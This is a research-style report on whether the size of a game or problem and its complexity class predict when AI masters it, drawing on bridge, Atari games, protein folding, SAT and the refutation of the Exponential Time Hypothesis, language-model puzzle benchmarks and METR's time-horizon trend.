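Both systems had help that made learning easier. AlphaStar first learned from records of human games. OpenAI's engineers rewarded their program for intermediate achievements as well as for winning, as Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) note in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*. A forecaster could not have worked out from the number of possible games how much easier this help would make learning.

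### Bridge

Bridge is the clearest exception to the rule that AI masters smaller games first. A deck can be dealt to four players in 5.4 × 10²⁸ ways, there are about 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ possible auctions, and the players can play their cards in at most (13!)⁴ ≈ 1.5 × 10³⁹ orders. The product is about 10¹¹⁵, so the game tree of bridge is smaller than the usual estimate for chess. Yet in 2024, 27 years after Deep Blue's victory, Kita, Koyamada and colleagues knew of no program that consistently beat the top bridge players (*A Simple, Solid, and Reproducible Baseline for Bridge Bidding AI*).

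Bridge programs reached human level at playing the cards long ago, but bidding is still their weak point, as it was in 1994. During the bidding, the 39 cards a player can't see can be distributed in 8 × 10¹⁶ ways. Once the bidding ends, one hand goes face up on the table, and the player who controls it has only 10.4 million possible arrangements to consider. This fits the idea that hidden information makes a game hard, but programs have already mastered Stratego, which has far more of it.

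In 2022, an AI program called NooK made headlines for outperforming eight bridge champions in a test that left out the bidding (ZME Science, 2022), which the poker researcher Noam Brown called "the hardest part" (Fortune, 2022). NooK and the champions played the same deals against the same robot opponents, and NooK did better in 67 of 80 sets.

Researchers disagree about how much bridge-bidding programs have improved. According to *Set-Based Retrograde Analysis* (2025), AI has made little progress in bridge in over 25 years, and virtually none in bidding. But Kita and colleagues list five programs that beat WBridge5, a former computer champion, by growing margins, from 0.25 points per deal in 2019 to 1.24 in 2024. Both accounts can be right, because beating an older program doesn't show that a new one plays almost as well as the best people.

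Learning to bid from scratch also seems difficult. When Kita and colleagues skipped the initial training on a million example deals, their program could no longer beat WBridge5. An earlier team had reported beating WBridge5 through self-play alone, but Kita's group could not reproduce that result. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026), one of five programs designed with the help of language models kept bidding up to contracts it could not make, and lost to WBridge5 by more than 5,000 points a deal.

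Bridge may be an exception partly because researchers chose to put less effort into it than into Go. It has probably never had a project on the scale of AlphaGo.

### Thirteen games

The six extra games change the correlation for tree size. Backgammon has about 420 continuations per turn and a game lasts about 55 turns, so the tree has about 420⁵⁵ ≈ 10¹⁴⁴ final positions. Plaat notes that a network with one layer of 80 hidden units was enough to learn the game. Backgammon and checkers were both mastered in 1994, so they share ranks 1 and 2. Bridge ranks last because no program has mastered it yet.

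| Game | Rank by tree size | Rank by date | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 1 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| Othello | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Bridge | 3 | 13 | 100 |
| Chess | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Backgammon | 5 | 1.5 | 12.25 |
| Chinese chess | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| No-limit poker | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| Shogi | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Go | 9 | 7 | 4 |
| Arimaa | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| Stratego | 11 | 12 | 1 |
| Dota 2 | 12 | 10 | 4 |
| StarCraft II | 13 | 11 | 4 |

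The squares add up to 149.5, so ρ = 1 − 897/2,184 = 0.59. Bridge contributes two-thirds of that total. Without it, the correlation is 0.88, higher than for the original seven games. If StarCraft II is counted as not yet mastered, because Grandmaster level is not champion level, the correlation with bridge included is 0.63.

Size therefore predicts the order of mastery fairly well outside chess-like games, with one large exception. But this version of the test is biased in favour of size, because researchers tend to move on to bigger games once they have mastered smaller ones. DeepMind took up StarCraft II after Go, so it could hardly have mastered StarCraft II first.

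The number of positions has no matching figure because no consistent count covers all thirteen games. Adding only backgammon to the original seven raises the correlation for positions from 0.79 to 0.85 and lowers that for tree size from 0.82 to 0.78.

### Atari games

Atari games offer a further check because researchers train the same program on dozens of them, which makes the effort per game more equal. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 became the first program to beat a human benchmark in all 57 games of the standard set. The benchmark was the performance of a professional games tester, not a champion. Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall, Solaris and Skiing were among the last games in which a program beat it.

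*Estimates for the Branching Factors of Atari Games* (Nelson, 2021) measured how fast the number of reachable states grows with each frame. A joystick allows up to 18 actions, but many have no effect at a given moment, such as when a character is mid-jump, and different actions often lead to the same state. Nelson's program listed about the first million states of 103 games and calculated the average growth.

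| Game | Branching factor per frame | Place among 103 games | How programs did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solaris | 7.40 | 2nd | Among the last mastered |
| Boxing | 3.92 | 5th | Far above the human tester by 2015 |
| Video Pinball | 3.42 | 7th | Far above the human tester by 2015 |
| Skiing | 1.58 | 33rd | Among the last mastered |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 1.45 | 37th | Among the last mastered |
| Pitfall | 1.39 | 40th | Among the last mastered |

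All four late games have branching factors above the median of 1.19, so the measure is at least slightly informative. But three of them have far lower branching factors than Boxing and Video Pinball, the two games in which DeepMind's 2015 program beat the human tester by the widest margins. Nelson leaves open whether a higher branching factor makes a video game harder. The figures also describe only the first moments of each game, which may not be typical of the rest.

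In Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, the main obstacle was sparse reward. A learning program improves by repeating actions that led to points, and in Montezuma's Revenge the player has to climb down ladders, jump over a skull and reach a key before scoring any points. If the first reward takes ten correct decisions in a row with four options each, random play finds it about once in a million attempts (4¹⁰ = 1,048,576). This difficulty is also combinatorial, but it depends on the distance to the first reward, which can't be inferred from the size of the whole game.

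Generals.io, an online strategy game, provides a cleaner example because the programmers changed only that distance. Players start at least 17 steps apart and win by capturing the opponent's base, which a beginner moving at random almost never does. Straka and colleagues found that this made training on the full game ineffective. They started with the bases 2 to 6 steps apart and moved them further apart as the program improved. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, the program beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

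### Data that would settle the question

In a better test, researchers would choose the games before anyone looked at the results, and use one measure of size that doesn't depend on details like the value of a chip. They would then train the same learning program on every game and record how much computing it needed to match the best human players. This would remove most of the differences in effort. If the program never reached that level at a game like bridge, the game could still be included, recorded as needing more computing than the largest amount tried. About 50 games would be enough to distinguish a correlation of 0.8 from one of 0.6.

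The Computer Olympiad would be a natural source for the list. One learning program, Athénan, won 11 of the Olympiad's 23 board games in a single year, according to CNRS News, so using the same method across games is realistic. But Athénan's medals came from beating other programs, and the test needs results against people. Many of these games have few serious players, so the human standard would vary, as it did for Arimaa. If the computing needed to master a game still rose steadily with its size, a forecaster could use a new game's size to predict when it would be mastered, by estimating when that much computing would become affordable.

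## Problems proved hard in theory and how AI fared on them

Complexity classes are even worse than size at predicting the order in which computers master games. Theorists have proved that checkers, chess, shogi and Go under Japanese ko rules, each generalized to an n-by-n board, are EXPTIME-complete. This means they are among the hardest problems in the class EXPTIME, so by this standard the four games are equally hard. Yet computers reached champion level in checkers in 1994, chess in 1997, Go in 2016 and shogi by 2017.

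Generalized Othello is PSPACE-complete and generalized checkers is EXPTIME-complete, so Othello is no harder in theory and probably easier. But programs reached champion level in checkers three years before they did in Othello, and researchers solved checkers sixteen years before Othello.

A game's complexity class can also depend on rules that have little effect on ordinary play. When Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein classified chess in 1981, they left out the fifty-move rule, which allows a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or pawn move. With that rule, games can't become exponentially long, so generalized chess drops into PSPACE.

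These are still the firmest hardness results for any task in this report, because the time-hierarchy theorem implies that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve an EXPTIME-complete problem. An NP-hard problem is intractable only if P and NP are different. Programs play at champion level in four games even though no program can efficiently solve the generalized versions.

### Protein folding

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and biologists have tried for decades to predict that shape from the order of the amino acids. In 1969 the molecular biologist Cyrus Levinthal estimated that a chain of 150 amino acids could take about 10³⁰⁰ shapes. Real proteins fold within seconds, and he estimated that a chain could try about 10⁸ shapes in that time.

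A common textbook version of Levinthal's estimate gives each of 100 links three possible positions, which makes 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷ shapes. At 10¹³ shapes per second, trying them all would take more than 10²⁷ years. This count is close to the number of chess positions, but Levinthal's own is far larger than the number of Go positions. The result depends on how finely one divides the possibilities, as it does with bet sizes in poker.

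In the 1990s several researchers proved that simplified versions of the protein folding problem are NP-hard. The best known is the HP model, which represents a protein as a chain of beads on a grid, where each bead either avoids water (H) or attracts it (P). A fold scores one point for each pair of H beads that are adjacent on the grid but not in the chain, and the task is to find the highest-scoring fold. For example, the chain H-P-P-H scores zero when straight, but bending it into a square brings its two ends together and scores one.

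Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved in 1998 that this folding problem is NP-complete on a cubic grid. They built chains whose H beads fill a perfect cube only if a given set of items fits exactly into a given set of bins. A fast program for folding every chain would therefore solve every such packing puzzle. An approximate answer is much easier to find, since William Hart and Sorin Istrail had already found a fast method that always achieves at least three-eighths of the best possible score.

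Ron Unger and John Moult published another of these proofs in 1993. They concluded that a natural protein can't be searching all possible shapes for the one with the lowest energy. A year later Moult co-founded CASP, a contest held every two years in which teams predict protein structures that laboratories have worked out but not yet published. Its main score runs from 0 to 100 and measures how much of the protein chain a team placed close to its true position. Moult considered a score of about 90 comparable to a laboratory result.

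For about a decade the best scores on the hardest proteins barely rose, and in 2016 they were still around 40. DeepMind's first AlphaFold raised the median to 58.9 in 2018. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 scored 87.0 on the hardest proteins and 92.4 across all proteins.

Many experts had expected to wait much longer. Venki Ramakrishnan, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, said the advance had come decades before many people in the field would have predicted. Janet Thornton, who had helped judge earlier contests, had begun to think nobody would solve the problem in her lifetime. The computational biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi came closer by extrapolating. After the 2018 contest, he wrote that the problem might count as solved in about four years if the new pace continued. A line through the 2016 and 2018 scores also reaches 90 in 2022, but nobody could have drawn it before the 2018 scores were available.

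Most of the jump must have come from a better method rather than faster hardware. Thompson and colleagues estimated that ten times more computing adds 6.7 points, so gaining 28 points in two years from more computing alone would have required about 15,000 times as much.

AlphaFold 2 does not search for the shape with the lowest energy. It works roughly as follows:

1. It looks up related proteins from other species in a database and lines up their sequences.
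2. A neural network looks for amino acids that tend to change together. If two of them touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a matching mutation in the other.
3. The network turns these clues into three-dimensional coordinates, using what it learned from well over 100,000 structures that laboratories had already determined.

The proofs from the 1990s concern finding the best fold for any chain, while AlphaFold 2 predicts how evolved proteins fold. Its accuracy drops substantially when the database holds fewer than about 30 sequences related to the protein, which is good evidence that it relies on information the proofs don't include.

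Evolved proteins are also unlikely to be worst cases. A cell needs its proteins to fold quickly and to the same shape every time. A chain with many competing shapes of similar energy would fold slowly or clump together with others, so natural selection tends to remove it. In most of the surviving chains, each small part is pulled towards its final position. If the 100 links in the textbook example could each settle independently, the chain would need at most 300 trials instead of 3¹⁰⁰. Real links affect one another, but Robert Zwanzig and colleagues calculated in 1992 that even a modest energy penalty for wrong positions reduces the folding time to a realistic length.

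If one of Berger and Leighton's packing puzzles were built from real amino acids, it probably wouldn't fold reliably in a cell either. So Unger and Moult's conclusion about nature was sound, but it didn't imply that prediction would be hard.

Computer memory and speed now seem to limit the prediction of larger structures more than the number of possible shapes does. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) describes a low-memory mode that lets a single computing node accurately predict the structures of systems with more than 10,000 units, such as amino acids and the atoms of small molecules. If each amino acid could take three positions, 10,000 of them would have about 10⁴⁷⁷¹ possible shapes.

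### Boolean satisfiability

Satisfiability, or SAT, is the problem from which theorists derive most other NP-completeness results. Xu (2026), in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (OpenAI Uses AI to Refute an Assumption That Supported Computer Science for Nearly 30 Years), explains it with switches. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and at least one of the three must be in its named position. The question is whether some setting of the switches obeys every rule. With n switches there are 2ⁿ settings, so trying them all soon becomes impossible as n grows.

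Chip designers nevertheless use SAT solvers to check circuits, and the solvers often handle industrial puzzles with millions of switches. Most of these solvers use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL). The solver guesses the position of one switch and works out what the rules then force. Suppose it turns switch A on. One rule then forces B on, another forces C on, and a third forbids B and C from both being on. A must therefore be off, which eliminates half of all possible combinations at once. The solver adds each rule it derives this way to its list, so it never repeats the same mistake.

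Random puzzles can be much harder, even when they are small. A random setting of the switches obeys a three-switch rule with probability 7/8, so a puzzle with n switches and m random rules has 2ⁿ × (7/8)ᵐ solutions on average. That average falls below one at about 5.19 rules per switch. Most large puzzles already have no solution above about 4.27, but a few with huge numbers of solutions keep the average up. Well below 4.27 almost every large random puzzle has a solution, and well above it almost none does, so a program could guess the answer from the number of rules per switch.

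There is no such shortcut near the critical ratio. A solver that has to prove that no solution exists can fail on puzzles with only several hundred switches, although other methods can often solve much bigger puzzles just below the ratio. Industrial puzzles are easier because people designed the circuits behind them, usually from parts that interact in limited ways, but nobody can fully explain why solvers do so well on them.

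Even the critical puzzles turned out to be a little easier than some theorists had conjectured. The conjecture was that, for long rules, no algorithm could improve on the savings of the known methods by more than a constant factor. In *Results on a Super Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis*, Vyas and Williams (2020) proved that an algorithm from 1998 exceeds that limit on random puzzles, including those near the critical ratio.

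### The travelling salesman

The 85,900-city tour mentioned earlier came from a chip-making problem at Bell Labs, where the cities were points a laser had to visit. There are about 10³⁸⁶⁵⁰⁰ possible tours. The method that stores the best route through each subset of cities would still take about 10²⁵⁸⁶⁸ steps. David Applegate, William Cook and colleagues proved the tour optimal in 2006, using about 136 years of processor time spread over many machines.

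Their program, Concorde, first solves an easier problem in which a tour can use a fraction of a road, as long as the fractions at each city add up to two. No real tour can be shorter than the minimum length it finds. The answer often contains separate loops, so the program adds a rule that at least two roads must leave each group of cities, then solves the problem again. Further rules raise the minimum until it equals the length of the best tour found, which proves that no shorter tour exists.

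The number of rules needed depends more on the map than on the number of cities. Stefan Hougardy and Xianghui Zhong designed a map of about 200 cities that takes Concorde several days, more than a million times as long as an ordinary map of similar size. A forecaster who knew only the class of the problem and the number of cities could not have predicted this gap.

In *AI and Intro Theory* (Computational Complexity, 2025), the theorist Lance Fortnow writes that an NP-completeness proof used to be a reason to give up on a problem but is now a starting point for trying other approaches.

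### Training neural networks

In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that training a neural network with only three nodes is NP-complete. Two nodes each compare a weighted sum of the inputs with a threshold, and the third combines their outputs. The task is to decide whether some choice of weights classifies every training example correctly.

Engineers have since trained networks with hundreds of billions of weights. They don't need a perfect fit, and their networks are much larger than the task requires, so many choices of weights usually work well. Blum and Rivest partly expected this. They called their theorems fragile and described a second network that was more powerful than the first yet could be trained in polynomial time. Treating the theorem as a forecast about neural networks in general would have been the same kind of mistake that van Rooij and colleagues made when they applied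 a result about arbitrary data to human behaviour.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

NP-completeness doesn't determine how much time a problem takes. If P and NP are different, SAT can't be solved in polynomial time, but the time needed for n variables might still grow much more slowly than 2ⁿ. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). Under ETH, there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT, the version with at most three variables per clause, needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case. The strong version, SETH, covers longer clauses. Under SETH, c approaches 1 as the clauses get longer, so the time needed approaches that of trying all 2ⁿ settings.

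The evidence for ETH was mainly that people had tried and failed to do better. Beame (2024), in *ETH, SETH and Fine-Grained Complexity, Lifting*, called it a reasonable conjecture because, after more than fifty years, the best algorithms barely improved on brute force. Uwe Schöning's 1999 algorithm for 3-SAT took about 1.333ⁿ steps. *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, a catalogue entry from August 2026, lists a record of about 1.307ⁿ. If the base kept falling at that rate, it would reach 1 around 2340.

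AI refuted ETH two months later. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input, in 14 million tokens of output. AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reports that OpenAI had independently found a refutation and that both companies announced their results on 26 October. OpenAI had asked Ryan Williams of MIT to lead an outside review, and Williams recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi, who had proposed the hypothesis. Xu quotes Impagliazzo as calling the first version completely unreadable, so the group prepared a clearer one.

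In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Fortnow gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm. Apart from a polynomial factor, it is

2^(O(n log log n / √log n)).

The fraction log log n / √log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the time eventually drops below 2ᶜⁿ for every positive c. That is enough to refute ETH, and therefore SETH.

But the fraction shrinks extremely slowly. Suppose the constant hidden by the O is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2. With 65,536 switches, log n is 16 and log log n is 4, so the fraction is 4/√16 = 1 and the formula gives 2ⁿ, the same as trying every setting. The formula doesn't beat the old record of 1.307ⁿ until there are about 10¹⁶⁸ switches. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the actual algorithm is even worse. It tries every setting on any puzzle with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ switches and rules,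 which includes any puzzle that could fit in a computer.

The refutation of ETH therefore had no effect on practical solvers, which had become good at industrial puzzles while most theorists still believed the hypothesis. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat CDCL.

In Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Fortnow wrote that computer scientists would probably not disprove SETH and several other such assumptions "in the near future". SETH survived for more than ten years, so the forecast was reasonable. He was less successful in 2022, when he wrote that AI was a long way from filling in the details of his informal proofs. He now admits that he failed to imagine AI finding the proofs itself within five years.

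Finding proofs is also hard in theory, since deciding whether a statement has a formal proof of limited length is NP-complete. OpenAI released solutions to 372 major open problems on 6 October 2026, but Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) notes that the company's AI had solved fewer than 10% of the problems it was given. This is typical of NP-hard tasks, where a program usually does well on many useful cases and fails on others, though the theory doesn't show which problems it will solve.

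### What is still hard

Many hardness results were unaffected by the refutation of ETH, but others had relied on it. Fortnow stresses that these others are not necessarily false. For example, ETH implied that no method for finding k mutual friends among n people is much faster than checking every group of k. That may still be true, but it now needs a different justification.

AI also strengthened some hardness results. OpenAI's October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, explains that this implies that, for many optimization problems, getting even a slightly better approximation than a standard method gives is NP-hard. One is Max-Cut, the problem of splitting a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that VP and VNP are different, which Aaronson (2026), in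 *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes as an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP.

| Claim | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| No polynomial-time algorithm solves generalized checkers, chess, shogi or Go (Japanese ko) | Proved, with no unproven assumption |
| No polynomial-size algebraic circuit computes the permanent, a relative of the determinant | Proved in November 2026 |
| No polynomial-time algorithm solves SAT, the travelling salesman problem, HP folding or three-node training | True if P ≠ NP |
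| No polynomial-time algorithm guarantees more than about 88% of the best Max-Cut | Used to need the Unique Games Conjecture, now needs only P ≠ NP |
| Measuring how many edits separate two texts of length n takes about n² steps | Lost its support when SETH fell |
| Finding k mutual friends among n people takes about nᵏ steps | Lost its support when ETH fell |
| Three-switch SAT takes 2ᶜⁿ steps for some c > 0 | False |

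Xu calls the refutation an important step towards settling P versus NP, which is still far from resolved. OpenAI's algorithm gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating a map into three-switch rules creates too many switches. Fortnow says that getting similar savings for every problem in NP would require reducing the time for SAT much further, to 2^(n^ε), where ε shrinks towards zero.

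The reasons to believe P ≠ NP are also better than the reasons to believe ETH were. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) includes a list of them from two years earlier. One is that many people have failed to find a fast algorithm for SAT, which the post says is not mathematical evidence. The post gives as a more convincing reason that a polynomial-time algorithm for SAT would yield one for every problem in NP. ETH failed without any consequence that sweeping.

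### What hardness proofs do predict

Hardness results do support one kind of forecast. If P ≠ NP, nobody will find a polynomial-time method that solves every instance of an NP-hard problem exactly. That forecast has held for more than fifty years, across tens of thousands of problems and through recent AI proofs. None of the successes described here contradicts it. AlphaFold 2 doesn't find the best fold of every chain, Concorde gets stuck on specially designed maps, and SAT solvers still fail on small random puzzles.

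This kind of mastery is closer to solving a game than to beating its champions, and people rarely need it. Cryptography is an important exception, because the designer deliberately picks hard cases. Fortnow makes the same distinction in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), writing that P ≠ NP could be true even if solvers and neural networks work well on the problems people care about.

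Fortnow also doesn't expect a proof that P ≠ NP in his lifetime, "by man or machine", because it would have to rule out every possible efficient algorithm, and nobody has a good approach. A reader replied that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematical research in months, and that people might once have said the same about the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres, whose proof had to rule out every possible arrangement. The reader has a point, since the refutation of ETH shows how quickly AI can overturn a long-standing belief about hardness. But even a proof that P = NP might not make any task easier in practice, because, as Fortnow notes, the algorithm could be too slow to ever use. The algorithm that refuted ETH is too slow in this way.

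## Do size measures predict what language models can do?

Puzzles for language models allow a cleaner test of size than most games do, because a researcher can give the same model hundreds of generated puzzles that share the same rules and differ only in size. The results bear on whether size predicts which puzzles a given model will fail and, separately, whether it predicts when a later model will solve them.

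### Bigger puzzles with the same rules

In *ZebraLogic*, Lin, Le Bras and colleagues (2025) gave language models 1,000 logic puzzles about rows of houses. Each house has several attributes, such as the owner's name, drink and hobby. The model has to use clues to work out every attribute of every house. One clue might be that Arnold doesn't live in the first house, or that the cook lives directly to the left of the milk drinker.

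With N houses, each attribute's values can be arranged in N! orders, so with M attributes there are (N!)^M ways to fill the grid. Three houses with three attributes give 216 ways, and six houses with six attributes give about 1.4 × 10¹⁷. For four of the models, the table shows the percentage of puzzles each one solved.

| Possible grids | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
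| Under 10³ | 97.2 | 98.4 | 84.7 | 81.3 |
| 10³ to 10⁶ | 92.1 | 95.7 | 28.9 | 22.5 |
| 10⁶ to 10¹⁰ | 78.0 | 73.5 | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| Over 10¹⁰ | 42.5 | 28.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

Every model did worse as the puzzles got bigger, so size predicts which puzzles a given model is likely to fail, but not how big they must be before its results start to decline. Llama 3.1 405B failed most puzzles with more than a thousand possible grids. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, solved most puzzles with up to 10 billion.

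Lin and colleagues also measured difficulty by running a conventional solver, Z3, on each puzzle and counting conflicts, the times it hit a contradiction and had to back up. A puzzle with no conflicts usually needs only straightforward deduction. Most models struggled on puzzles with more than about 20 conflicts. An early version of o1 wrote about 400 tokens of reasoning per conflict on puzzles with fewer than 20, but the amount levelled off above 30, where the model may have reached its limit.

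Conflicts usually increase with size, but not always. *Blackboard Intelligence Can Surpass Autoregressive on Globally Constrained Problems* (2026) describes a set of house puzzles with about as many possible grids as Lin's but far more conflicts. In random satisfiability puzzles, the number of conflicts can change while the size stays exactly the same. A puzzle with 75 switches always has 2⁷⁵ possible settings, but *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (2026) shows that a solver has to guess most often near the critical ratio of rules to switches. *Can Large Language Models Reason?* (2024) and *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (2025) therefore use this ratio to set the difficulty of puzzles for language models. If a model does worse near the critical ratio, the number of settings can't be the reason.

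### Short puzzles that models failed

Size is a much worse guide when the puzzles have different rules. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), a paper from Apple, tested reasoning models on four puzzles, including Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing. In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.

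Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect at Tower of Hanoi with five disks but failed River Crossing with three pairs of people, where it usually made an illegal move after about four correct ones.

| | Tower of Hanoi, 5 disks | River Crossing, 3 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Moves needed | 31 | 11 |
| Possible states | 243 | At most 128 |
| Options per move | At most 3 | Up to 21, before the safety rule |
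| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly always succeeds | Fails |

River Crossing has fewer states and a shorter solution than Tower of Hanoi. Only the branching factor correctly suggests that River Crossing is harder. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by the AI model Claude Opus, makes the similar point that Tower of Hanoi needs many moves but no search, because a simple rule determines each move.

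Shojaee and colleagues suggest instead that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models may have seen few of them in training. They conclude that computational complexity alone is not enough to rank puzzles by difficulty for a language model. Nobody has tested either explanation directly. If training data is the reason, a forecaster can't work out a puzzle's difficulty from its rules.

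The main finding of the Apple paper was that accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size in every puzzle. Lawsen raised three objections to calling this a failure of reasoning:

- Some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) gives the rule that a boat for k people can carry n pairs across only if k is at least 4 or n is at most 2k − 1. A boat for three can therefore take at most five pairs, but the original tests included six or more.
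- Writing out every move takes a lot of text. At about 10 tokens per move, a 13-disk solution needs some 82,000 tokens, and the models had a limit of 64,000. Some models stopped early and wrote that they wanted to avoid making the answer too long.
- When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, they nearly always got it right, though the number of trials was small.

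In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. Their main result still holds. The models already failed River Crossing at three pairs, and with eight disks their first wrong move came around move 40 of 255, long before the text limit mattered. The program test shows that the models knew the method, but Shojaee and colleagues found that putting the method in the prompt didn't help the models carry it out move by move.

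Random slips can't fully explain the collapse either. If a model makes each move correctly with probability p, it completes T moves with probability p^T. If "nearly perfect" at five disks means 95%, the same error rate per move would give about 66% at eight disks, but hardly any of Claude's eight-disk solutions were correct. Its error rate per move must have risen with the size of the puzzle. Even that pattern was irregular, since Claude got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but fewer than 50 with twelve.

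### When later models passed the same tests

Lin and colleagues described the decline on large puzzles as a "curse of complexity" that suggested inherent limits in current models. The decline lasted only a few months. When their paper appeared in February 2025, the best overall score was o1's 81.0%. *From Natural Language to Exact Cover* (Skaisgiris, Pammer and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 91.7% for the 31 January 2025 version of OpenAI's o3-mini. LLM Stats' *ZebraLogic* page lists 95.0% for Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, which Alibaba released on 21 July 2025, and 97.3% for a later Qwen model.

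These overall scores imply a minimum score on the largest puzzles. Of the 1,000 puzzles, 200 have more than 10¹⁰ possible grids. A model that scores 95.0% overall fails 50 puzzles, so even if all 50 are among the largest 200, it solves 75% of that group. The best model in Lin's original results solved 42.5% of the group.

Willison (2025) notes in *Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507* that the July model is also not a reasoning model. The best non-reasoning model in Lin's original results was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 36.2% overall, 28.9% on medium puzzles and 1.0% on the largest. Better training later raised scores on the medium and largest puzzles at almost the same time, although a forecaster who looked at Sonnet's scores would have expected a long wait between mastering one group and the other.

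| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| House puzzles with over 10¹⁰ grids | 42.5% (February 2025) | At least 75% (July 2025) |
| Tower of Hanoi | Collapse at about 8 disks, or 255 moves (June 2025) | 20 disks, or 1,048,575 moves (November 2025) |
| River Crossing | Collapse at 3 pairs (June 2025) | Two models hold up at every level tested (April 2026) |

The Tower of Hanoi result comes from *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), which describes a system built from language models rather than a single model answering once. To have a 50% chance of completing about a million moves without a mistake, a system can average at most roughly one error per 1.5 million moves.

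The River Crossing result comes from *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026), which tested six models on nine puzzles at increasing levels of difficulty. GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro remained reliable at River Crossing, while the other models often failed from the second level on. GPT-5 Pro also solved satisfiability puzzles up to the sixth level, while most models failed from the third. But it failed Tower of Hanoi at the fourth level, which Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 passed. A measure based only on the puzzles can't explain why different models fail on different ones.

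Their results also include a model that failed a small puzzle but solved a much larger one. In the water jug puzzle, the player must measure an exact amount using two jugs. Jugs of 3 and 5 litres have only 24 possible states, and larger jugs don't add many, yet every model failed at the fifth level. A Rubik's Cube has 4.3 × 10¹⁹ states, and DeepSeek V3.2 solved it at the sixth level. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the models received the list of turns that had scrambled the cube and could solve it without any search by undoing those turns in reverse order.

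Tools change which sizes a model can handle. Skaisgiris and colleagues built 400 house puzzles with up to 1.1 × 10⁴⁶ possible grids each, more than the number of legal chess positions. OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b solved none of them alone, because it always reached its limit of about 30,000 tokens before answering. The researchers then had it translate the clues for a conventional solver. The model tried again if the solver found no solution, which meant it had made some clue too strict, or several solutions, which meant it had made one too loose. With this help, it solved 84.75% of the puzzles.

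The amount of text a model is allowed to write can matter more than the size of the puzzle. With the same solver but only 4,096 tokens per attempt, gpt-oss-20b solved 33.5% of the largest puzzles in Lin's set. With the larger token limit, it solved 70.6% of puzzles that had at least a trillion times as many possible grids.

### The length of a task in human time

A rival measure of difficulty is how long a task takes a person. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, used it to track AI progress for the research organization METR. They timed experts on software and research tasks, gave the tasks to AI models, and fitted a curve that relates each model's success to the human time. One way to write such a curve is

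chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the time the task takes a person and β controls how steeply success falls. When t equals h the chance is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. If β is 1 and the horizon is two hours, the model succeeds at 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. The horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. Extending this trend gives a predicted date, which a count of possible states can't. A month of work is about 167 hours, or 6.5 doublings beyond o3, so at the seven-month rate models would reach it in just under four years. Kwa and colleagues predicted that AI would automate many month-long software tasks within five years, if the results carried over to real work.

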